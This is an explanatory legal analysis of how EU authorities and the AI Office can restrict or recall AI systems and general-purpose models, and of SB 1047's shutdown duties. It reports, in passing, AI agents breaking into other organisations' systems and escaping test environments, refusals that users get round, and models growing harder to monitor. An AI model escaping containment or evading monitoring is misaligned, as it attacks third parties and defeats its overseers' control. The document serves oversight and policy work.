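Article 82 requires the authority to act when a high-risk system meets every requirement but is still dangerous. The provider's own duty to withdraw the system may not cover this case.

According to the European Commission's *Article 82* page, the authority must first evaluate the system and consult the body that protects the right concerned. It must then require the operator to take all appropriate measures to end the risk, and may set a deadline. If disabled applicants fared badly even though the software firm had followed sound practices against bias, the authority could still make the firm act.

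Ending the risk under Article 82 may require taking the tool off the market, although the article doesn't mention withdrawal or contain the 15-day limit. The Commission reviews every measure taken under the article, even if no state objects, and has no fixed deadline for its decision. Article 82 has no provision for a firm that refuses to comply, but the general product law lets an authority ban or recall a product when the risk persists.

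Article 80 covers providers that wrongly classify a system in a listed use as not high-risk. An authority with sufficient reason to doubt the classification must check it. If the system is high-risk, the provider must bring it into compliance by a date the authority may set. A provider that misses the date faces fines, and the authority must take the same provisional measures as under Article 79. A provider that misclassified the system to avoid the rules also faces fines.

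An authority can use Article 80 only if it finds the misclassified system. The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have ended the duty to register such systems in an EU database. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected, warning that the deletion would slow the authorities' response, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. The final law kept registration but reduced the information that providers must enter.

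Article 83 covers missing formalities, such as the CE marking, the technical documentation or the authorised representative. The authority must tell the provider to correct them. If the provider does not, the authority must restrict or ban the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled, and it does not have to show that the system is dangerous. If the Canadian firm's representative ends its mandate over a suspected breach and the firm appoints no successor, the authority could arguably remove the tool for that reason alone, without proving bias.

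### Faster action against serious risks

The general product law also applies to AI systems, except where the AI Act has more specific rules. Under Article 16 of the product law, an authority must act if a product breaches the applicable rules or is liable to endanger its users' health or safety. It can require that the product be repaired, no longer supplied, immediately withdrawn or recalled, or made inoperable. If the danger arises only in certain conditions or for certain users, the authority can require warnings instead.

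Article 19 covers serious risks, meaning those whose likelihood and severity call for rapid intervention, even if the effects are not immediate. The authority must ban the product from the market or, if nothing else would work, have it withdrawn or recalled. It must base its decision on a risk assessment, and a risk is not serious merely because a safer rival product exists. If no other effective means exist, the authority can have online content about the product removed. If the seller does not comply, it can require internet companies to restrict access to the website or app. Such a restriction could matter for a tool that a Canadian firm supplies online.

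Article 73(8) of the AI Act adds a deadline by requiring an authority to take appropriate measures under Article 19 within seven days of receiving a provider's report of a serious incident. If the software firm reported the discrimination on 4 April, the last day allowed, the German authority would have to act by 11 April, almost three months before the order in the table. But Article 19 covers only serious risks, and the authority might decide that a biased shortlist does not require rapid intervention. Any ban would apply only in Germany at first, although the authority must alert the Commission if the effects extend beyond Germany.

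### What authorities can use before December 2027

Article 79 took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but left the enforcement powers in place. Authorities can therefore use the Article 79 procedure now, but only against breaches of rules that already apply.

Recital 157 of the Act, reproduced on the legal website Springlex, names three targets for the procedure: high-risk systems that present a risk, prohibited systems, and systems that break the transparency rules and present a risk. For recruitment tools and other listed uses, the position is as follows:

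| Power | Breach or danger | Usable before 2 December 2027? |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 79 and 81 | Prohibited practice | Yes; for sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 79 and 81 | Breach of the transparency rules that presents a risk | Yes |
| Articles 79 and 81 | Breach of the high-risk requirements | No |
| Article 80 | Wrong classification as not high-risk | No |
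| Article 82 | High-risk system that complies but is dangerous | No |
| Article 83 | Missing formalities for a high-risk system | No |
| Regulation 2019/1020, Articles 16 and 19 | Breach of a rule already in force | Yes |
| Regulation 2019/1020, Articles 16 and 19 | Danger without a breach | Arguably, at least for users' health or safety |

The rules for high-risk systems in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The transparency rules include a duty to mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply with this duty.

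If the software firm had sold its biased tool in 2026, a market surveillance authority could have evaluated it under Article 79 but would have had no high-risk requirement to enforce. Discrimination law would still have applied to the bank. The last row of the table is uncertain because the general product law protects the interests that the applicable product rules cover, and a provider could argue that the AI Act's rules on its system do not apply yet.

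The gap will only partly close in December 2027. An older tool keeps its exemption if its design has not changed significantly, and it then also remains outside Articles 80, 82 and 83. An authority can still act if the tool involves a prohibited practice.

### Which authority decides

Each member state designates its own market surveillance authorities, partly according to the type of AI system. The authority that already checks medical devices normally also checks the AI in them. A financial supervisor is responsible for systems directly connected with a bank's financial services, such as those that assess loan applications. Hiring staff is probably not such a service, so another authority would supervise the bank's recruitment tool.

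Since 2 August 2026, Article 75, as amended by the Omnibus, has given the AI Office exclusive competence over two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's provider or another company in the same corporate group. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

The first group has exceptions, which stay with national authorities:

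- systems related to products under the EU safety laws listed in the Act, such as medical devices;
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply;
- systems that law enforcement or border authorities provide, and those that financial institutions provide in direct connection with their financial services;
- high-risk systems for the administration of justice.

Recruitment is not on the list, so if the model's developer launched its own hiring tool, the AI Office alone could order the developer to withdraw it. The German authority would still supervise the bank, as an unrelated customer. In the example, the software firm and the developer are separate companies, so the German authority supervises both the firm and the bank, unless the tool is part of a very large platform.

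### What the AI Office can order

References to the AI Office in the Act legally mean the Commission. Over the systems in its charge, Article 75a gives it the enforcement powers of a market surveillance authority. It can:

- require an operator to end a breach or remove a risk;
- require any of the steps listed in Article 16(3) of the general product law, including an immediate withdrawal or recall or making the system inoperable;
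- ban, restrict, withdraw or recall the system if the operator fails to act or the risk persists;
- have online content removed or access restricted, if a serious risk leaves no other effective means.

In the usual, slower procedure under Article 75c, the AI Office sends the company its preliminary findings, decides that the company has broken the Act, and orders it to comply within a reasonable period. The company can offer commitments, which the AI Office may make binding instead of continuing the case.

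Articles 75a to 75d contain no separate power to take interim measures while a case is pending. The AI Office can still act quickly, because it too may skip the prior hearing in an urgent case. A provider might object that an immediate withdrawal order bypasses Article 75c. Recital 33 of the EU's Omnibus favours the AI Office on this point because it names the Article 16(3) measures as powers that the Office may use directly, although it also says the Office may not use a general power to avoid the limits on a more specific one.

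The seven-day rule for serious incidents also applies to the AI Office. Before the Office restricts or withdraws a system, it must notify the national authority in each affected market, but it does not need their consent. Article 75 does not limit a decision to one country, so the Office could apparently stop a system across the EU without waiting the three months allowed for objections.

A company that ignores an order faces fines and daily penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum daily payment would be about €1.4 million.

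### Arguments for and against a central authority

Recital 31 gives coherence as the reason for the change. The Commission already supervises general-purpose models, and a fault in a chatbot may come from the model it runs on. A single authority can examine both the chatbot and the model, and avoid contradictory orders from several countries. It can also end the problem across the EU at once, whereas a national ban may take months to spread to other countries.

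For very large platforms, the argument is that the Commission already supervises them under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. But under Recital 32, information from a case under one law may be used in a case under the other only if the company agrees, which may reduce the benefit.

In their opinion on the proposal, the data protection bodies warned that national authorities might be unable to act if the AI Office does nothing, according to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. eucrim's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* adds that they wanted clear limits on the AI Office's exclusive competence and a continued role for the Data Protection Supervisor over systems used by EU institutions. The final law preserved that role. It also lets a national authority ask the AI Office to investigate, but the AI Office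 has up to four months to say whether it will. In that time, a national authority in charge of its own case could have ordered a withdrawal and imposed a national ban.

The AI Office's resources are another concern. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) says the Commission will give the office adequate staff, money and technical means. In the Omnibus, this promise is subject to the EU's budget procedure and appears in a recital, which does not bind the Commission as an article would. The Commission must assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources.

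If the AI Office is slow, national authorities can still limit the harm in one way. They still supervise deployers unrelated to the model's developer, so the German authority could probably order the bank to stop using a hiring tool that the developer had built. It would have to give the same order to every other German employer that used the tool, and the developer could keep selling it.

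## When the European Commission can restrict or recall a general-purpose model

In the recruitment example, a national authority can ban the hiring tool, but only the European Commission can make the developer withdraw the model that the tool runs on. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office. A market surveillance authority that wants action taken against a model has to ask the Commission to act.

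Suppose the developer's newest model has been on sale in the EU for a month when researchers show that it can break into hospital networks and shut them down with little help from a user.

### The provider's duties under Article 55

Article 55 applies to providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. The Commission can add other models, for example because of their capabilities or number of users.

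The developer must test such a model, partly by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level and protect the model and its hardware against attack. It must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. The systemic risks listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and threats to fundamental rights, so attacks on hospital networks qualify.

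Article 20 requires the provider of a non-conforming high-risk system to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, but Article 55 does not mention withdrawal. The developer could therefore train the model to refuse requests about hospital networks, keep it on the market and argue that it has mitigated the risk. That argument fails if users easily get round the refusals and no other safeguard works, because only withdrawing the model would then reduce the risk. A developer that kept selling it would arguably be in breach. Any duty to withdraw a model under Article 55 is at most implied, and the Commission would have to establish it case by case.

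### What the Code of Practice adds

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the Commission in 2025. Under Commitment 4 of its Safety and Security chapter, a signatory must decide in advance which systemic risks it will accept, using measurable tiers based mainly on a model's capabilities. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks meet those criteria. If they do not, or foreseeably soon will not, the signatory must make them acceptable before proceeding. It must withhold the model, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary, and must also add safeguards and reassess the risks.

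Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta signed none of it.

As a signatory, the developer both writes the criteria and applies them. If it has set its limit for cyberattacks high enough, it can find the hospital risk acceptable and keep selling without violating its own reading of Commitment 4. The AI Office can disagree, but it depends heavily on the developer's own tests. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and other groups criticise this reliance on providers' declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results itself (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

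The Code is voluntary, so breaking Commitment 4 does not automatically breach the Act, but it still has legal consequences. Signatories use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, and the AI Office may monitor whether they follow it. A signatory that ignored its own limit would lose that defence and give the Commission good evidence that it had not mitigated the risk. A provider that has not signed the Code must show that it complies by other adequate means. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that such a provider can also expect more requests for information.

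### How a case reaches the Commission

The Commission may open a case on its own initiative, for instance after reading about the hospital research in a newspaper. It may also learn of the danger from the developer's incident report. Under Article 89(2), a company that builds systems on the model can complain that the developer has broken the Act. The software firm could do so if the developer refused to explain why the model marks down gaps in a work history. The AI Office has also set up a reporting channel for such companies and a tool for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

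Article 90 also allows a scientific panel of independent experts to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority of the panel and must give reasons and the relevant facts. If at least a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider.

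After an alert, the Commission may use its powers once it has informed the board of member states' representatives, but it does not have to. Even if the experts agreed unanimously that the hospital model was dangerous, the Commission could lawfully leave it on sale. The Commission can also act without an alert.

### Information requests and evaluations

The first formal step is usually a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documents that the Act requires the developer to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the purpose of the request and set a deadline, but the Act does not specify how long that deadline must be.

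If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, in particular after an alert. In both cases, it must first consult the board.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs these procedures, lets the European Commission ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it, up to the full access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer cannot watch the tests.

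This access makes the evaluation more reliable, because outside testers who use only the public version of a model may see its refusals and miss what it can do without them. It also creates a security risk, because weights are easier to steal once they leave the developer's servers. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, asked for better protection of models and stronger rights of defence in its comments on the draft, *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026). The final text requires outside experts to maintain security protocols and allows the developer to object to an expert who lacks independence.

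### Dialogue, commitments and the final request

The European Commission's *Article 93* page sets out what the Commission can do next. "Where necessary and appropriate", it may request a provider to:

- comply with the general duties of model providers in Articles 53 and 54, such as those on documentation, copyright and authorised representatives;
- mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation has given rise to serious and substantiated concern about it;
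- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. The developer of a model with systemic risk can then offer commitments, such as letting only vetted security firms use the model's hacking abilities. The Commission can make these commitments binding and close the matter, which Christoph compares to settlements in EU competition cases. The Commission can reopen the matter if the developer breaks a commitment or the risk changes significantly.

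Since the dialogue is optional, a developer cannot delay a withdrawal by insisting on one. But it has the procedural rights in Article 94, which applies the general product law's rules to model providers. The Commission must give its reasons and explain how to appeal. The developer has the same right to a hearing as a company facing an order against an AI system, with the same exception for urgent cases.

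### Whether a "request" is an order

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a developer withdraw its model, while other parts of the Act let authorities "require" companies to act. A developer might conclude that it can decline the request.

Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any provider with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The same maximum applies to providers that breach other rules for model providers, withhold information, give misleading information or refuse access to a model. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for failures over information and access, but Article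 101 sets it at 3%. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) and a legal briefing on Mondaq also give 3%.

A request to withdraw a model is in effect an order, because the developer can be fined for not complying. The developer could therefore probably challenge it in the EU courts as a binding act. The request would stay in force during the challenge unless the court suspended it.

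The Commission can also go no further than a fine under these articles. It cannot itself ban a model or have online access to it blocked, though it can do both with an AI system. A developer that earned €2 billion a year from its model in the EU could decide to pay €300 million and carry on, at the risk of further fines. If the developer also sells a chatbot built on the model, the AI Office could use its wider powers against the chatbot, but not against an unrelated firm's hiring tool built on the same model.

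### Whether the Commission needs a breach or a proven risk

Article 93(1)(c), which covers withdrawal and recall, sets no condition of its own. Read literally, it lets the Commission request a recall whenever that is necessary and appropriate, whereas a request to mitigate a risk also requires a prior evaluation and serious, substantiated concern. The Commission could then take a model off the market more easily than it could ask for better safeguards.

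The lawmakers probably did not intend to let the Commission restrict or recall models at will. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would have to explain why a milder step would not be enough. The measure must also be necessary for some purpose, most likely ending a breach or averting a systemic risk. Christoph reads the article this way, describing restriction and recall as the most extreme use of a power that the AI Office has once it identifies non-compliance or a serious systemic risk.

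The literal reading has one sensible use. Suppose a developer has tested its model properly, reported everything and followed its own safety framework, but researchers demonstrate that the model can still shut down hospitals. The developer may not have breached any obligation, and a full evaluation could take weeks. On this reading, Article 93(1)(c) would let the Commission restrict the model based on the researchers' demonstration, provided it could defend the decision in court.

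The wording of Article 93(1)(a) also supports a broad reading of Article 93(1)(c), because it covers the duties in Articles 53 and 54 but omits the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. If a developer refuses to test its model for cyberattacks at all, the Commission cannot use point (a) to request compliance. It can fine the developer for the breach, evaluate the model and request mitigation, or restrict the model under point (c).

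### What "recall" means for a model

Article 3 defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. By analogy, withdrawing a model would end supply to new customers, while recalling it would also cut off existing customers or have their copies returned or disabled. A restriction could be much narrower. Cornelißen suggests that particular versions or functions might be unavailable in the EU, so the developer could switch off the model's ability to run code and keep the rest.

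If the model runs on the developer's servers, a recall would disable the hiring tool for all ten employers, even though the Commission had made no finding against the software firm. Translation services and coding tools that use the model would also stop working. Article 93 does not expressly require the Commission to consult these companies or give them time to switch models, but a measure without a transition period would be easier to challenge as disproportionate.

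A recall achieves much less once the developer has published the weights, because the developer cannot disable copies that others have downloaded. Since Article 93 applies only to providers, the Commission cannot use it to make an unrelated cloud company stop hosting a copy. The Commission would also struggle to fine the developer for copies outside its control, because Article 101 requires intent or negligence.

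### Unreleased models and use outside the EU

The Commission can probably prevent a model's first release. Its implementing regulation refers to preventing a model "from being made available on the market", wording that fits a model nobody outside the company can use yet. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not expressly grant this power, and a developer that planned to sell only in the United States could object that the Commission had no authority over its model.

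It is harder for the Commission to restrict a model's training or internal use, because the steps named in Article 93(1)(c) all concern the market. They do not include ending a training run or stopping the developer's engineers from using an unreleased model. Article 2(8) also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development. The two provisions are consistent if the developer must address such risks once it brings the model to the EU market, but they give the Commission little basis to act if it never does.

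Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, and that lawyers argue the research exemption takes such tests outside the Act. The Commission evidently disagrees, at least in part. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said its first requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

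The exemption for research before release ends when a model reaches the market, so it is narrower than the lawyers' argument implies. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that one of the two OpenAI models that attacked the platform Hugging Face was Sol, then the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exemption did not cover later tests of it. The lawyers' argument is stronger for the unreleased models.

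The power is also limited to the EU market, because making a model available means supplying it there. The Commission could make an American developer block European customers, but the developer could go on serving everyone else, and someone in Brazil could still use the model to attack a hospital in Spain. A recall therefore protects Europeans from harm that comes through products sold to them, but does little against attacks launched from elsewhere unless the developer decides to stop the model worldwide.

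Providers have extra time to bring older models into compliance, which also delays enforcement. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2027 as the start of full enforcement against those models.

### Whether the Commission can act within hours

The ordinary sequence of questions, answers, evaluation and dialogue could easily last months, since most of its steps have no fixed deadline. The implementing regulation contains a faster option. Before it opens proceedings for a fine, the Commission may order interim measures by decision, including keeping a model off the market. It needs two things:

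- urgency due to a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects;
- a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, meaning that a first look at the evidence points to a breach.

The regulation sets no notice period for this decision. In the hospital example, the Commission could treat the ease of the attack as a sign that the developer had not mitigated the risk, and order the developer to stop supplying the model the same day. If the developer had apparently done everything Article 55 requires, the Commission could not order interim measures. It would have to use Article 93 and rely on urgency to skip the hearing.

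A developer could challenge an interim order by arguing that the Commission gave itself the power to issue one. The Commission adopted the implementing regulation under provisions of the AI Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings, and Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures. An implementing regulation may fill in the details of a law but may not add essential elements. The Commission could answer that interim measures only impose earlier a restriction that Article 93 already allows.

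It is also somewhat unclear whether the Commission can fine a developer directly for ignoring an interim order. Article 101 mentions measures requested under Article 93 but not interim measures ordered under the later regulation. The Commission might have to fine the developer for the underlying breach instead, or repeat the order as an Article 93 request.

A developer may not withdraw its model as soon as the Commission orders it to. Before fining a developer that refuses, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, so the model could remain on sale for three weeks or more before any fine. Most large developers would probably comply sooner to protect their other business in the EU and avoid bad publicity.

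### The record since August 2026

The implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, but the Mondaq briefing gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right because Mätzler worked with companies affected by the new rules and quotes the title of the request, and because 29 August was a Saturday.

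The requests fell into two groups, according to Mondaq. One concerned security, external testing and monitoring models after release. The other, about copyright and transparency, went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (September 2026).

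On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about attacks by OpenAI's agents. Cornelißen quotes Regnier as replying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Regnier added that it was high time for providers to get their advanced models under control, but he did not announce a measure against any model. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely, but notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised the possibility in connection with specific incidents.

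The Commission has asked more questions since then. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the incidents the first enforcement test of the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays that report, says the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It sent them further questions on 6 November (the date is from DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

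| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | Enforcement powers over model providers begin |
| 24 August | First formal requests for information |
| 7 September | Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed an incident report |
| 11 September | Spokesman says the Commission can recall models |
| 9 October | Scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| 14 October | Virkkunen discusses the requests in a speech in Dublin |
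| 6 November | Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |

No measure under Article 93 had become public by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page describes the October meeting but mentions no qualified alert. Structured dialogues can take place in private, so the Commission may have taken steps that it has not made public.

### Doubts about capacity and political will

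Critics doubt that the AI Office has enough people. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gave similar figures earlier in the year. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if those two teams got all the new posts, they would have 110 people between them. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030.

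A handful of lawyers can draft an urgent restriction if the danger is obvious, so the small staff matters more for testing models. Finding out whether a model can attack a hospital requires specialists whom the companies also want to hire, and the Commission has to repeat much of the work whenever a developer releases a new version. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should therefore concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. The AI Office can also draw on outside help. Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

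Even with more staff, the Commission could not act on dangers it had not heard about. In an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Regnier would not say when OpenAI had filed its report about one of these cases, which makes it hard to judge whether the company met the duty to report without undue delay.

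The doubts about political will mainly concern the United States. Soares reports that after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Most of the developers the Commission might need to stop are American. Before August, researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission, urging it to use its new powers firmly. The open letter that Uuk describes asked EU leaders in November to take every available step, including evaluations, fines and removing models from the market.

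Virkkunen said in the Dublin speech quoted by Bot Mutiny that "we stand ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules. She told ECO that enforcement always begins with requests for information and that the Commission could open investigations later. Enforcement of the Digital Services Act followed the same order. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers, and none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, according to Christoph. That law mostly concerns harm that builds up gradually, such as illegal content on a platform. That pace suits a missing copyright summary but would be far too slow for a model that can shut down a hospital. There, the Commission would have to use its urgent powers, which it had not publicly done by early December.

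## How SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability

The European Commission's powers over a general-purpose model mostly begin when the model reaches the EU market. California's SB 1047 would have applied earlier, requiring a developer, before training began, to have a way to shut the model down. Suppose the bill had become law and applied to the model in the previous example, which can break into hospital networks.

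### What a full shutdown covered

In the final text that the California Legislature passed in August 2024, a full shutdown included every derivative of the model that the developer controlled. A derivative could be an exact copy, a copy combined with other software, or a copy with new abilities, such as access to the internet. A developer that switched off the main version but kept an identical copy running for some customers would therefore not have carried out a full shutdown.

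Fine-tuning, or further training, could also produce a derivative. If the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, the result would have been a new covered model. Whoever did the fine-tuning would have become its developer, with a separate duty to be able to shut it down.

A copy fine-tuned with less computing power than the bill's threshold was meant to remain a derivative of the original model. But read literally, the final text included such a copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would leave out most cheap adaptations. This looks like a drafting error, because the June 2024 version had no minimum cost.

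The bill did not define "controlled". If a cloud company hosts a copy of the model under a contract that lets the developer end access, the developer arguably controls that copy.

### The capability before training

Section 22603(a)(2) would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", but it did not set a time limit in hours. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the bill, points out that developers could choose the method. For a model on the developer's own servers, a tested procedure for ending the training run and cutting off every user might have been enough.

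A shutdown capability that worked on the first day of training could become inadequate once thousands of customers used the model. The bill would have partly addressed this by requiring the developer to re-evaluate its capabilities and safeguards every year. From January 2026, an independent auditor would also have checked each year whether the developer complied. A federal bill proposed in 2026 contains a similar shutdown requirement.

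Shutting down a model can be dangerous. If hospitals used the model to prioritise emergency patients, a sudden shutdown could delay treatment. The bill would therefore have required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. For example, the developer could warn the hospitals first or switch off their copies last.

The developer had to consider the disruption a shutdown could cause to infrastructure, but this duty did not forbid a disruptive shutdown. It covered only infrastructure whose failure would have a debilitating effect in California, so the developer did not have to consider hospitals in Spain, for example.

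### Whether the developer had to use it

The bill also required the developer to write a safety and security protocol before training, setting out how it would manage the risk of critical harm. The protocol had to describe in detail "the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". No provision directly stated that the developer must shut the model down when those conditions were met.

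There is a good argument that the bill imposed this duty indirectly. Section 22603(a)(4) required the developer to ensure that the protocol "is implemented as written" and to make senior staff responsible for compliance. The protocol also had to make compliance a condition of training or operating the model, and its requirements had to be clear enough for an outsider to check. Suppose a developer had written in its protocol that it would shut the model down if the model copied itself to an outside server. If that happened and the developer did nothing, it would not have implemented the protocol as written.

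The developer could reply that the bill only required it to describe what it would do. The drafting history supports this argument. The California Legislature's draft of 5 June 2024 required a description of the conditions that "would require the execution of a full shutdown". Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced this with the conditions under which a developer "would enact" one. The committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), explains many of the amendments but gives no specific reason for this one.

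The first reading seems better because a duty to implement a protocol as written would mean little if the developer could ignore the protocol's most important part. The blog thezvi likewise summarised most of the bill's safeguards as having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

Even on that reading, the developer chose the conditions for a shutdown. It could promise to shut a model down only after an attack had killed people, or leave out attacks on hospitals. It could also change the protocol through a procedure it had written itself, and had 30 days to publish a material change. A developer that expected to meet one of its conditions could try to rewrite that condition first.

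The bill limited this freedom somewhat by requiring the developer to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks. A court could have compared the developer's protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and an extremely narrow shutdown condition would have been evidence that the developer had not taken reasonable care.

### The ban on dangerous use and release

The ban in section 22603(c) on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm did not depend on the protocol. It also applied to derivatives. Critical harms included:

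- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same level of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, if its conduct would be a serious enough crime for a human;
- other harms of comparable severity.

The ban would cover the hospital model if it created an unreasonable risk of attacks on that scale. An attack on one small clinic would probably not reach that scale.

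The ban would also have amounted to a duty to stop after release, at least for models on the developer's servers, because it covered making a model available and had no exception for models already on sale. A developer that discovered the danger a month after launch would have had to withdraw the model or reduce the risk to a reasonable level. That would not necessarily have required a full shutdown. The developer could, for example, have restricted the hacking ability to vetted security firms.

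The final ban also covered most internal use. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, noted in July that the bill did not mention private use, so its effect on companies with in-house models was unclear. The August version prohibited every use of a dangerous model except training it, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law. Engineers could test the hospital model but not use it to write the company's software.

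The ban would not have applied to training. The draft of 5 June would have required a developer to "refrain" from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained, but the privacy committee removed this requirement. If a model broke into another organisation's systems during a genuine test, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, the ban would not have required the developer to end the test. Only the conditions in the developer's own protocol, or its general duty of reasonable care, might have required that.

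The bill's duties on developers, including the ban, also would not have applied to a product or service to the extent that they strictly conflicted with a contract between the developer and a federal body.

### Operators of computing clusters

Section 22604 would have placed a separate shutdown duty on operators of large computing clusters when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator would also have had to identify the customer and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model.

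This would have provided a second way to stop the hospital model if its developer rented the machines and either refused to act or had lost control of its own systems.

The bill did not state when the operator must cut off a customer. The June draft had called for a capability to shut down "in the event of an emergency", but the final version removed that phrase. Unlike the developer, the operator would not have had to publish conditions for a shutdown or consider the effects on critical infrastructure. The operator would also have needed a right to cut off its customer, presumably under their contract, because section 22604 did not expressly grant one.

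The threshold left out many smaller customers, because running a finished model usually takes far less computing power than training one. Someone who rented a few machines to run a downloaded copy of the hospital model would probably not have triggered the operator's duty.

An operator that breached section 22604 would have faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. The $50,000 and $100,000 penalties would have done little to deter a large cloud company.

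### What the attorney general could ask a court to do

Under the bill, no state agency could have ordered a shutdown itself, so the attorney general would have had to sue for a violation and ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The court could also have granted "any other relief" it considered appropriate. It could therefore have ordered the developer to withdraw the hospital model under the ban, and arguably to carry out a full shutdown if nothing less would end the violation.

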